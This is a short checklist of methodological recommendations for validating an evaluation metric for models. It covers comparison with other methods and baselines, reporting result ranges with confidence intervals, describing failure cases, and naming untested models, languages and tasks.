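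- Compare the metric with a different method for the same construct, a similar method for a different construct, and a simple baseline such as accuracy, answer length or model size.
- Give the range and median of the result over the defensible specifications, and the share in which each model leads, with confidence intervals and a list of the options left out.
- Describe a sample of cases where the metric failed.
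- Name the models, languages and tasks for which there is no evidence yet.
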